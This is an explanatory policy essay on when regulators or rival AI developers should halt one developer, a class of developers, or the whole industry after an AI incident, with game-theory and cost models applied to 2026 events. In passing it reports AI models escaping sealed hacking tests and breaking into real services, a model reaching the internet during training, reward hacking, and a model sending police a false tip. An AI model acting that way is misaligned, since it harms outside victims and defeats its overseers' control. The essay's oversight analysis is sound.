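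The dates don't establish that the companies kept quiet for commercial reasons. OpenAI said that it notified Australia after discovering the activity (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). The 84 days are counted from the breach, so they may include many weeks when the company didn't know about it. Anthropic took almost as long, 83 days, to disclose that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so Anthropic had little to gain by hiding it. Google knew by late July, but it may have thought that telling the victims was enough.

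These cases also can't show which scope of halt discourages reporting more, because no regulator had said in advance what a report would trigger. Any incidents that developers concealed are missing from the record. Anthropic's quick disclosure in July, nine days after OpenAI's, fits the idea that admitting a problem is less damaging once a rival has done so, but ordinary conscientiousness would explain it equally well.

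### Rewards, penalties, duties and evaluators

A regulator can reward prompt reporting without weakening the protection a halt provides. It could waive fines for developers that report promptly, or inspect them first when they are ready to restart. It could also respond to a report by asking other developers to check for the fault while they keep working, and halt only those that find it or refuse to look. A report would then disrupt rivals much less than if it triggered an automatic industry-wide halt, so they would have less reason to want it suppressed.

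Heavier penalties for concealment can work, but if a developer is liable only for incidents it knew about, it can protect itself by not looking for them. The penalties therefore need to come with a duty to keep logs and search them. The reporting deadline should run from discovery, so that a developer that finds an old incident has not already missed the deadline.

California and the European Union both legally require developers to report some incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model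 deceiving its developer to get around controls can count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Most of the 2026 break-ins hurt nobody, so the law may not have required developers to report them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would hardly matter to a developer facing the losses in the example above.

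The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, enough to outweigh even the $160 million loss in the example. But the Act's definition of a serious incident also centres on actual harm, so a developer could leave a near miss unreported.

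Independent evaluators working inside the companies would make concealment harder. In the example where both developers have to stop, raising the chance of discovery from 30% to 60% cuts the fine needed to deter concealment from $233 million to $67 million. Evaluators can also lead a developer to incidents it has missed, as METR's investigation did at Anthropic.

An evaluator loses nothing directly when a halt stops the whole industry, so it has less reason than a rival to keep quiet about an incident. But it needs the developer's permission to work, and a developer that dislikes its findings might not invite it back. A law could guarantee evaluators access to logs and let them report serious incidents directly to the regulator without the developer's consent.

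## Getting rival AI developers to stop together

No US regulator can order every frontier developer to stop training, so for now a joint halt after an incident would depend on rivals agreeing to one. Each may want a joint halt but still refuse to stop first.

### Why each waits for the other

Suppose an incident at developer A may have come from a fault that developer B shares. Each can either continue training or stop until it has fixed the fault. The invented scores below rate each outcome for each company, based on its profits and its exposure to the danger.

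| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A 2, B 2 | A −3, B 3 |
| A continues | A 3, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better by continuing, whether or not B stops. If B stops, A gets 3 instead of 2, and if B continues, A gets 0 instead of −3. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 0, although both would prefer to stop together and get 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking the promise.

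Agreement becomes much easier if the fault frightens both companies enough that training alone is worth only 1. Each then prefers to stop as long as the other does. But stopping alone still costs 3, so each has to be fairly sure of the other. If A puts the chance that B stops at p, it should stop if

2p − 3(1 − p) > p

which means that p must be more than 0.75. Companies in this position mostly need reassurance, while companies in the first position also need a penalty for cheating. Which position AI developers are in depends partly on how dangerous they think their own training is. Felstead points out that each laboratory might also believe it is more careful than its competitors, and so conclude that it should keep going.

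### A model of the race

A developer can also keep going with less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. They assume that:

- Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters.
- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest c − s wins.
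- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others pick. Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and it has now made those wins more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

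s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ set at 1, the paper's formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capabilities | Chance if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. More surprisingly, information about rivals can also raise the risk. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has no particular reason to think the race is close. Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

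The model of the race leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that teams stop and the harm that a team can cause without winning. In 2026, AI models from several developers broke into real systems during tests and training, before any developer had won the race. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the result about information is a useful warning for anyone designing a joint halt. Rivals need to know that a developer has stopped, but telling them how good its unfinished model is could make the race worse when training resumes.

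### Coordinated pausing and its four versions

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, the 2023 proposal for a class halt among developers, has five steps, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
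3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop developing and releasing their own similar models.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only once they have reached set safety thresholds.

The scheme takes effect when a model fails a test, so it would have to be changed to cover incidents. The September escape at OpenAI exposed a gap in a network filter, which a test of the model's abilities wouldn't necessarily reveal. The agreement could also name certain incidents as triggers, such as a model reaching the internet from a sealed environment. Developers would also have to agree in advance which models count as "similar", since a company could otherwise exempt its own by pointing to a difference in training.

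Alaga and Schuett offer four versions of a coordinated pause, which differ in how firmly they bind developers. In the loosest, developers promise nothing and pause under public pressure. Because there is no agreement, this version carries little risk under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, but no developer can count on its rivals to pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' policies on criteria including whether they would pause development if safeguards proved inadequate. None scored above 50% on that criterion, and eight scored 25% or less. Meta's policy was firm about stopping, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. That is a poor rule for a shared fault, because a danger that every developer's model poses isn't unique to any of them.

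In the second version, developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to tell each other about failures, and to pause. Companies would find this easier to rely on, but courts are also most likely to condemn it as an agreement to limit output. Courts sometimes weigh the benefits of such a limit when an industry can't exist without one, as sports leagues can't exist without agreed rules. Even then, safety might not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead points out that the promises, notices and checks that would make a pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

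In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor instead of a joint contract. If one developer's model fails, the auditor tells the others to pause. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion, but one company's failure would still reduce another's output. And if the developers pay the auditor's fees, it may hesitate to halt them all.

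The fourth version is a law requiring developers to pause. It removes the antitrust problem and binds companies that would never have signed a contract, but it would be hard to pass and its thresholds would be hard to keep up to date. Without such a law, the common auditor looks like the best remaining option, preferably with written government approval. US antitrust agencies had general guidance on cooperation between competitors until 2024. They have since opened an inquiry into issuing new guidance, and several respondents asked for protection for safety work.

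### The proposals of 2026

According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. It also said a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but it left all three to later talks.

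The OpenAI break-in and a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. In August, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts, Anthropic urged the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace "as soon as possible". It also revealed that it had delayed its own work twice that year. In February it had rolled back the training of Mythos Preview after finding that the model was gaming its rewards, and in April it had frozen some of its reinforcement-learning environments. It hadn't disclosed either delay at the time, and a secret pause can't persuade a rival to pause too, even if it makes a model safer.

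On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

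Amodei thought it a mistake to treat the Hugging Face break-in as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the break-in had been its own fault, but he did not ask them to stop. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training", only leaving enough time to make models safe and for outsiders to confirm it. He said he had seen little sense in the 2023 call for a pause because researchers could not learn much from the weaker models of the time about how powerful ones go wrong, whereas current models give them plenty to study.

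His second step raised the antitrust problem, so he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with the essay that day. Musk replied "Dario is right", as quoted in Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Altman went further and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. He later said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law.

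The rivals agreed on a striking amount, but very little of it was about stopping. The only specific promise Altman matched was about evaluators. Nobody named a model to delay, a rate of progress or an incident that would trigger a halt.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry shouldn't police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Suspicion of Anthropic is reasonable, since a slowdown that affects everyone equally tends to keep the leader in front. That is a good argument for letting someone else set the pace, but a weaker one against slowing down, because Altman agreed even though his company was behind.

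Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opposed giving the companies any antitrust exemption. President Trump, who didn't want to slow American companies while they were competing with China, rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

By the end of November, it was harder for a rival to tell whether Anthropic would stop than it had been in June. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He may have meant a long or general pause, in which case Anthropic might still join a short one after an incident.

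### The consumers' lawsuit

Six days after the September essay, four people who pay for chatbots filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. They argue that customers get less for their money if the companies improve their products more slowly than they would under competition. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are asking for an injunction and triple damages.

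The complaint relies on executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. It describes the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. They take Altman's refusal to wait for a waiver as a sign that the companies meant to go ahead without one. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

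The plaintiffs will have difficulty showing that the companies agreed to limit anything. Welcoming a rival's essay isn't obviously a contract, and letting evaluators into the building doesn't reduce output. A statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, is more helpful to them. A day after Altman's remark about not waiting, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to see internal documents, the companies' discussions in those weeks may matter more than the essay. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a slowdown made their subscriptions worse, which won't be easy because the companies kept releasing new models that autumn.

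The case was at the complaint stage on September 20, and no ruling appears to have become public since. The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because defending an antitrust case can take years. It also shows a weakness in Amodei's request, since a Justice Department promise not to sue wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like these. Full protection would have to come from Congress. Felstead favours narrow protection for safety cooperation, but shares the worry about a general exemption in an industry with so few large companies.

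European law offers no waiver either. Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual antitrust exemptions in 2004. Since then, it has written informal protection for only one kind of standard agreed between competitors, sustainability standards.

For now, the safest course for a developer that has an incident is to tell its rivals what went wrong and let each decide alone whether to stop. That would have been enough for rivals to start looking for the Hugging Face fault in their own systems, but it wouldn't reassure a company that will stop only if the others do.

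### What governments can order now

| Power | Whom it reaches | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All developers of the most powerful models, but one at a time | Release in the EU |
| US export controls | One developer by private letter, or all by published rule | Foreign access to models, and training only where foreign staff take part |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | All large frontier developers | Neither training nor release |
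| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Neither training nor release |

The EU has the strongest of these powers over release. If the European Commission evaluates a model and finds serious grounds for concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Every developer of a sufficiently powerful model has the same duties to assess and reduce risks, including risks from development. But the Commission would have to make a separate case about each model, and it can't order a company in California to stop a training run. It could make the finished model harder to sell in Europe, which might persuade the company to stop, but not if the company plans to use the model only in its own research.

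Export controls can act faster, as the June order against Anthropic did, but they were designed to control what leaves the country. US limits on selling advanced chips abroad make training harder for foreign developers in general, and a government couldn't use them to produce a two-week halt after an incident.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the three state laws as transparency legislation. Developers' disclosures under these laws can help officials decide on a halt, but the laws don't let officials order one. California came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, including during training, but the governor vetoed it. Even that bill mainly required the ability to shut down and would not have set up a regulator to decide when every developer had to use it.

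President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on September 29. It mainly covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord has since had some practical effect. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Those auditors could later help verify a halt, though the Accord doesn't commit anyone to halting.

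So neither these powers nor Anthropic's main proposal in June could stop frontier training at every developer. Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing for all models above a computing threshold, and a government power to block a model that posed unacceptable risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. These measures would cover the whole industry, but only at release. The legislation he outlined in November would also apply before release, with speed limits meant to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. A law aimed at incidents would also need an emergency power to stop training for a few weeks while developers look for a shared fault.

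### Checking that everyone has stopped

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation to make a joint halt work. In the first payoff table, A scores 3 by secretly continuing while B stops. Suppose inspectors catch A with probability d, and B then resumes before A has gained anything, so that A scores 0. A would rather keep its promise if

3(1 − d) < 2

or in other words if d is more than one third. If inspectors are slower and A has gained 1 point by the time they catch it, they need to succeed more than half the time. A penalty for cheating would lower both figures.

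Training can be hard for inspectors to tell from other work. It uses the same chips that serve customers, and in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, just as it does for a customer. Inspectors would want to check whether the model's weights are changing, which requires access to the developer's systems. They would also need a list of all the computers the developer owns or rents, since it could move a training run to a data centre it hadn't mentioned.

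Embedded evaluators are the obvious people to do this. According to Constantin, Anthropic's plan gives them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. In a television interview reported in 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, he suggested that evaluators could also say what pace of development they can keep up with, which might help set a limit on it.

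Both leading developers now have such evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that six METR staff have employee-like access, and that the company can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with four organisations, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. A delay might do no harm to an ordinary safety report, but it would make a report on a two-week halt too late to be useful, because rivals need to know within days if someone has cheated. Evaluators should therefore be free to report immediately whether the developer has stopped, while keeping everything else confidential. That would also limit the danger from shared information in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

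Developers have some experience checking each other directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but Felstead notes that those models had already been released to the public. Few companies would let a competitor examine a model still in training, so a third party would have to do it.

Any agreement will leave someone out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if the US has little or no lead over China, a pause has to include China from the start. If the lead is larger, the US could stop its own developers first and use the time to negotiate. Governments could use their control of advanced chips to pressure those who refuse to join, although this works less well against a country with plenty of its own computing power or against developers who have obtained the weights of an American model.

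Developers outside the agreement matter much more when the halt is long. Suppose the best of them is six months behind and keeps its usual pace. A two-week halt would use up about a twelfth of the leaders' lead, while a six-month pause could use up all of it. The real loss might be smaller, because a developer that learns partly by copying the leaders' released models will slow down when the leaders do. Competition with China is therefore a serious objection to a long pause, but a fairly weak one to the halts of about two weeks that OpenAI has managed on its own.

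China might also learn from an American incident without joining a halt. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline between the two governments. A warning over that line could prompt Chinese developers to check for the same fault, but American inspectors could not tell whether they had.

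## Choosing the scope after an AI incident, with numbers

After an incident, a regulator won't know how likely the next accident is or what it would cost. A rough calculation can still show which scope of halt is cheapest on given assumptions, and which assumptions matter most. All the inputs in this example are illustrative:

- There are five frontier developers. One of them, A, has had an incident caused by a fault in how it trains its models.
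- There is a 30% chance that all four of the others share the fault and a 70% chance that none does.
- A developer that trains with the fault has a 5% chance each month of an accident costing $100 billion. Its expected loss is 0.05 × $100 billion, or $5 billion a month.
- Halting a developer's frontier training costs $1 billion a month and removes the danger while it lasts.
- The fault takes three months to repair.

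### When stopping the others pays

Halting one of the other developers for a month costs $1 billion. It saves $5 billion if that developer has the fault and nothing if it doesn't. If s is the chance that the others share the fault, the halt saves 5s on average, so it pays when

5s > 1, or s > 1/5

At s = 0.30, each extra developer halted saves $1.5 billion a month for $1 billion.

Displaced work lowers this threshold slightly. Suppose half of A's work moves to its four rivals, perhaps because they rent the computers that A leaves idle. The rivals then do the work of 4.5 developers, and if they have the fault, their expected loss rises from $20 billion a month to $22.5 billion. Halting them still costs $4 billion, so it pays when s exceeds 4/22.5, or about 0.18. The change is small because four companies share the extra work. With only one rival, the threshold would fall to about 0.13.

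This assumes that all of A's halted work is lost. If the half that moves to a rival is worth just as much there, halting A alone wastes only $0.5 billion a month, and the threshold goes back to 0.20.

### Three plans for three months

A single-operator halt costs $3 billion for A's lost training. The other four keep working, and the expected loss from their accidents is

4 developers × 3 months × $5 billion × 0.30 = $18 billion

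The total is $21 billion. An industry-wide halt costs 5 × 3 × $1 billion = $15 billion, with no accidents.

The third plan halts all five developers for two weeks (half a month) while a rival checks for the fault. If the check is positive, all five stay halted for the remaining two and a half months; otherwise, only A does. As in the earlier example, the check finds a shared fault 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none, so the probability of a positive result is 0.275. The probability that the fault is shared and the check misses it is 0.06.

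| Part of the plan | Cost if it happens | Probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five halt for two weeks | 5 × 0.5 = $2.5 billion | 1 | $2.50 billion |
| The check finds the fault and all five stay halted | 5 × 2.5 = $12.5 billion | 0.275 | $3.44 billion |
| The check is clean and only A stays halted | 1 × 2.5 = $2.5 billion | 0.725 | $1.81 billion |
| The check missed a shared fault and four developers train with it | 4 × 2.5 × 5 = $50 billion | 0.06 | $3.00 billion |
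| Total | | | $10.75 billion |

So checking first saves more than $4 billion compared with halting everyone for three months. Most of this saving comes from the check rather than the two-week halt. If the other four carried on training while the rival checked, the first two weeks would cost $3.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion, and the whole plan would cost $11.75 billion. A regulator that cannot halt the others can therefore get most of the benefit by making them check.

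The cheapest plan depends on how likely it is that the others share the fault:

| Chance that the others share the fault | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | Halt A only |
| 1.5% to 20% | Halt A, and have the others check while they keep working |
| 20% to 54% | Halt everyone for two weeks and check |
| Above 54% | Halt everyone until the repair is done |

A check can't change the decision if the chance of a shared fault starts below 1.5%, because it stays under 20% even if the check finds something. The same is true if the chance starts above 54%, because it stays over 20% even if the check finds nothing.

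### Which inputs change the ranking

Each row of this table changes the original example as described. Costs are in billions of dollars, and the last plan always follows the result of the check.

| Change | Single-operator halt | Industry-wide halt | Two-week halt and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 15 | 10.75 |
| An accident costs $25 billion | 7.5 | 15 | 8.5 |
| An accident costs $500 billion | 93 | 15 | 22.75 |
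| Halting costs $4 billion per developer-month | 30 | 60 | 34 |
| The repair takes one month | 7 | 5 | 4.15 |
| The repair takes six months | 42 | 30 | 20.65 |
| The check takes two months | 21 | 15 | 13.3 |
| The check finds a shared fault only 20% of the time | 21 | 15 | 17.95 |
| Half of A's work moves to rivals when only A halts | 23.25 | 15 | 11.1 |
| As above, and half of all work moves abroad when everyone halts | 23.25 | 26.25 | 20.5 |

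The accident's expected cost matters most and is the least well-known input. A single-operator halt is the cheapest of the three options if an accident costs less than about $32 billion, or if it costs $100 billion but its monthly chance is below 1.6%. An industry-wide halt is cheapest if an accident costs more than about $242 billion, because the 8% chance of a shared fault that remains after a clean check is then too dangerous to accept.

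The assumed 5% is probably pessimistic. If the others share the fault, 5% implies a 46% chance that at least one of them has a $100 billion accident within three months. Models from at least four developers broke into real systems in 2026, and none of those incidents cost anywhere near that much. A regulator who thought 1% was more realistic would choose the narrow halt.

The length of the repair changes the ranking only if it falls to two weeks, when checking first and halting everyone become the same plan. The length of the check matters more in practice. Anthropic found its first three break-ins within a day of starting to look, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, reported that OpenAI expected its wider review to take months. Keeping everyone halted for a two-month check would use up most of the saving, so it would be better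 to halt everyone only for a quick search and continue the longer one after work resumes.

A weak check is worse than a slow one if the regulator trusts it. If a check finds a shared fault only 20% of the time when one exists, the chance of a shared fault stays above the 20% threshold even after a clean result, so the regulator should keep everyone halted. A clean result justifies letting the other operators restart only if the check finds shared faults at least 45% of the time.

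Foreign developers outside the halt affect the ranking if they take over halted work, but not by continuing their own, which they do under every plan. If they are as likely as the others to have the fault, and no more careful, an industry-wide halt becomes more expensive than halting A alone once about 37% of the halted work moves abroad. That seems unlikely in two weeks, because developers can't rebuild a large training run elsewhere that quickly, but it is more plausible over three months.

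### Is $1 billion a month realistic?

OpenAI's revenue reached about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), and its adjusted operating loss was about $10.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion*). Together, these figures imply costs of about $20.9 billion for the quarter, or $7 billion a month.

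That is a loose upper limit for a large developer. It includes the cost of serving customers, which continues during a training halt and brings in money, and the salaries of people who can do other work in the meantime. Some of the computers can also do other work, as OpenAI's did in August. But halting does not save a developer much. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reported that OpenAI lost $10.1 billion in the second quarter and that its revenue had since grown by around 50%. OpenAI's costs therefore rose by roughly $4 billion in a quarter that included the August pause and most of the September one.

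The $1 billion in the example is about a seventh of OpenAI's monthly costs. If a halt wasted $1.5 billion, just over a fifth, an industry-wide halt and a single-operator halt would cost the same. Checking first remains the cheapest of the three options until the waste reaches about $3.2 billion, close to half of OpenAI's monthly costs. Smaller developers would presumably lose less than OpenAI, which lowers the average. So $1 billion is a reasonable guess, but the choice between halting one developer and halting all five for the full three months is sensitive to it.

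### What the model leaves out

In the model, a 5% chance of losing $100 billion counts as no worse than a certain loss of $5 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, especially if the loss included deaths or an AI that nobody could get back under control. A regulator can end an unnecessary halt early but can't undo an accident like that, which is a reason to act even when the chance is somewhat below 20%.

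The calculation also leaves out the benefits that a halt delays, such as medical research or repairs to vulnerable software that the next models would have made possible. If the public lost $0.5 billion in such benefits for each month that each developer was halted, the full cost would be $1.5 billion and the threshold would rise to 0.30, which equals the chance assumed in the example. People who expect enormous benefits from the next generation of models will want far fewer halts than people who fear a permanent catastrophe. The calculation can't settle that disagreement, but it shows how large the benefits or the danger would have to be to change the decision.

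The calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that either all the other developers share the fault or none does. If each instead has an independent 30% chance of having it, the expected cost is still $10.75 billion, provided every developer checks its own systems and only those that find the fault stay halted. But one rival's clean result is then no evidence about the other three, so a regulator can't rely on a single check.

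### What to halt on July 21, 2026

We can test the procedure on the 2026 incidents using only what was public on each date. The probabilities for each date are rough judgements.

A regulator first has to decide which activity to halt. The July incidents happened in hacking tests, and halting those costs much less than halting training. If halting the tests cost $50 million per developer-month and removed the whole $5 billion expected loss, it would be worth the cost whenever the chance of a shared fault was above 1%. Even if only a tenth of the danger came from such tests, the threshold would be 10%.

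By the evening of July 21, the public knew that OpenAI's models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. No other developer had reported anything similar, but rivals were testing models of comparable ability, and OpenAI expected such incidents "to become more commonplace" as models got better at hacking.

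Nobody could have ordered a class halt on the faulty software that day, because OpenAI described it only as third-party software that stored packages for its researchers. OpenAI did not name the product, Artifactory, until July 28, so other developers couldn't check whether they used it.

For hacking tests with safeguards off, it was defensible to estimate a 30% chance of a shared fault, well above even the 10% threshold. The right order would have stopped OpenAI's tests until it had repaired its network, and other operators' tests for up to two weeks while they searched their logs. For training, the evidence of a shared fault was much weaker, and the chance was perhaps 5%. On the example's figures, that supports asking the other operators to check their training runs without pausing them.

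### What to halt on July 30, 2026

On July 30, Anthropic became the second developer to disclose an incident, and *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) named Irregular as the testing partner involved. *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (Moon, 2026) reported OpenAI's admission that its agents had got into accounts elsewhere. OpenAI counted four accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident and a few more in separate evaluations, so the trouble was not limited to one test.

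Two of the five leading developers now had the same fault, a hacking test that could reach real systems, and the chance that others had it was probably above one half. The two companies' models had reached the internet in different ways, so a regulator looking for a single broken part would have found no match. The shared fault supports a class halt on all such tests, starting with Irregular's, until someone independent has confirmed that each environment is sealed and that staff are watching it live.

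Anthropic's first review had covered only cybersecurity tests, so it had little bearing on training. The case for letting training continue during checks was about as strong as it had been nine days earlier.

The public also learned of some incidents days after the organizations involved did. The UK AI Security Institute detected its own incident on July 28, and Irregular told OpenAI about another on July 29, but neither became public until August 4. A regulator with the power to demand reports could have known on July 30 that a third tester had the problem, and could have learned from Irregular about other developers too.

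### What to halt on September 18, 2026

Google's confirmation on September 18 added little reason to widen the halt. Irregular told Sabin that the months-old break-ins came from the same issues as the other companies' cases, and that it had fixed them all weeks earlier. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular had also said in early August that there were no "current open issues". If an outside expert could confirm the repairs, a halt on Irregular's customers should have ended by September 18 and not been restarted.

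A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, which left them with different expectations about internet access. Any developer could have the same misunderstanding with any contractor, so the halt on hacking tests should have continued wherever a developer and its contractor had not agreed in writing on what a model could access.

The more important news had come earlier in September. Anthropic had found that its newer models still took harmful actions in simulation, and had halted part of its training. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in described reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, as a common problem in both training and tests. These findings raised the probability that developers shared a fault in training, perhaps to around 20%.

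At exactly 20%, a two-week halt for checks and a check without a halt each cost $9 billion. The evidence about training was still indirect, so the better order was probably to give every developer two weeks to find and close any route from its training runs to the internet, and to halt any developer that refused or found a route it couldn't close.

Two days later, an OpenAI model found such a route during training. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. An order on September 18 would almost certainly have come too late to prevent the escape, but ordering a check of training networks in July would have left about eight weeks to find the gap. The escape shows that the checks should have covered training from the start. It did little known harm, so it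 doesn't show that halting all training in July would have been justified.

### The best case for each scope

A single-operator halt is best when one developer's actions caused the incident and its rivals have checked properly for the same problem without finding it. For example, an engineer might switch off a network filter to speed up a run, and a model might then escape, while the other four developers show from automatic records that their filters were on. Halting those four as well for two and a half months would cost $10 billion and prevent about $4 billion in expected accident losses, even allowing for the 8% doubt that remains after a good check.

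The situation on July 30 was close to the ideal case for a class halt. Several developers shared the same dangerous activity, a regulator could have listed them within days, and the developers could have stopped it while continuing most of their other work. Such a halt can also cover developers that have had no incident without assuming that all their work is unsafe.

An industry-wide halt on training is justified only if the accident is very costly or nobody can check for the fault. Suppose a model copied itself out of its developer's control, nobody could find all the copies, and the cause seemed to be a training method that every developer used. Such an accident could easily cost more than $242 billion, the point at which a clean check stops being reassuring. Nobody could contain a second escape either, much as no company in 2010 could have cleaned up a second large oil spill. In that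 case, $2.5 billion would be a low price for the first two weeks of an industry-wide halt.

### A checklist

1. Stop the activity that caused the incident at the operator where it happened, and save the logs and the model.
2. Describe the suspected cause so that another developer can search for it, and list everyone who might have it.
3. Estimate the chance that they share the fault, the monthly loss if they do, and the cost of halting only the activity involved.
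4. Divide that cost by the loss. If the chance of a shared fault is higher than the result, halt the others while they check. If it is lower, have them check while they work.
5. Test each search on known cases before trusting a clean result.
6. Keep the halt on developers that find the fault or refuse to look, and release the rest.
7. Set a restart condition and a review date, and repeat the estimates whenever important evidence arrives.

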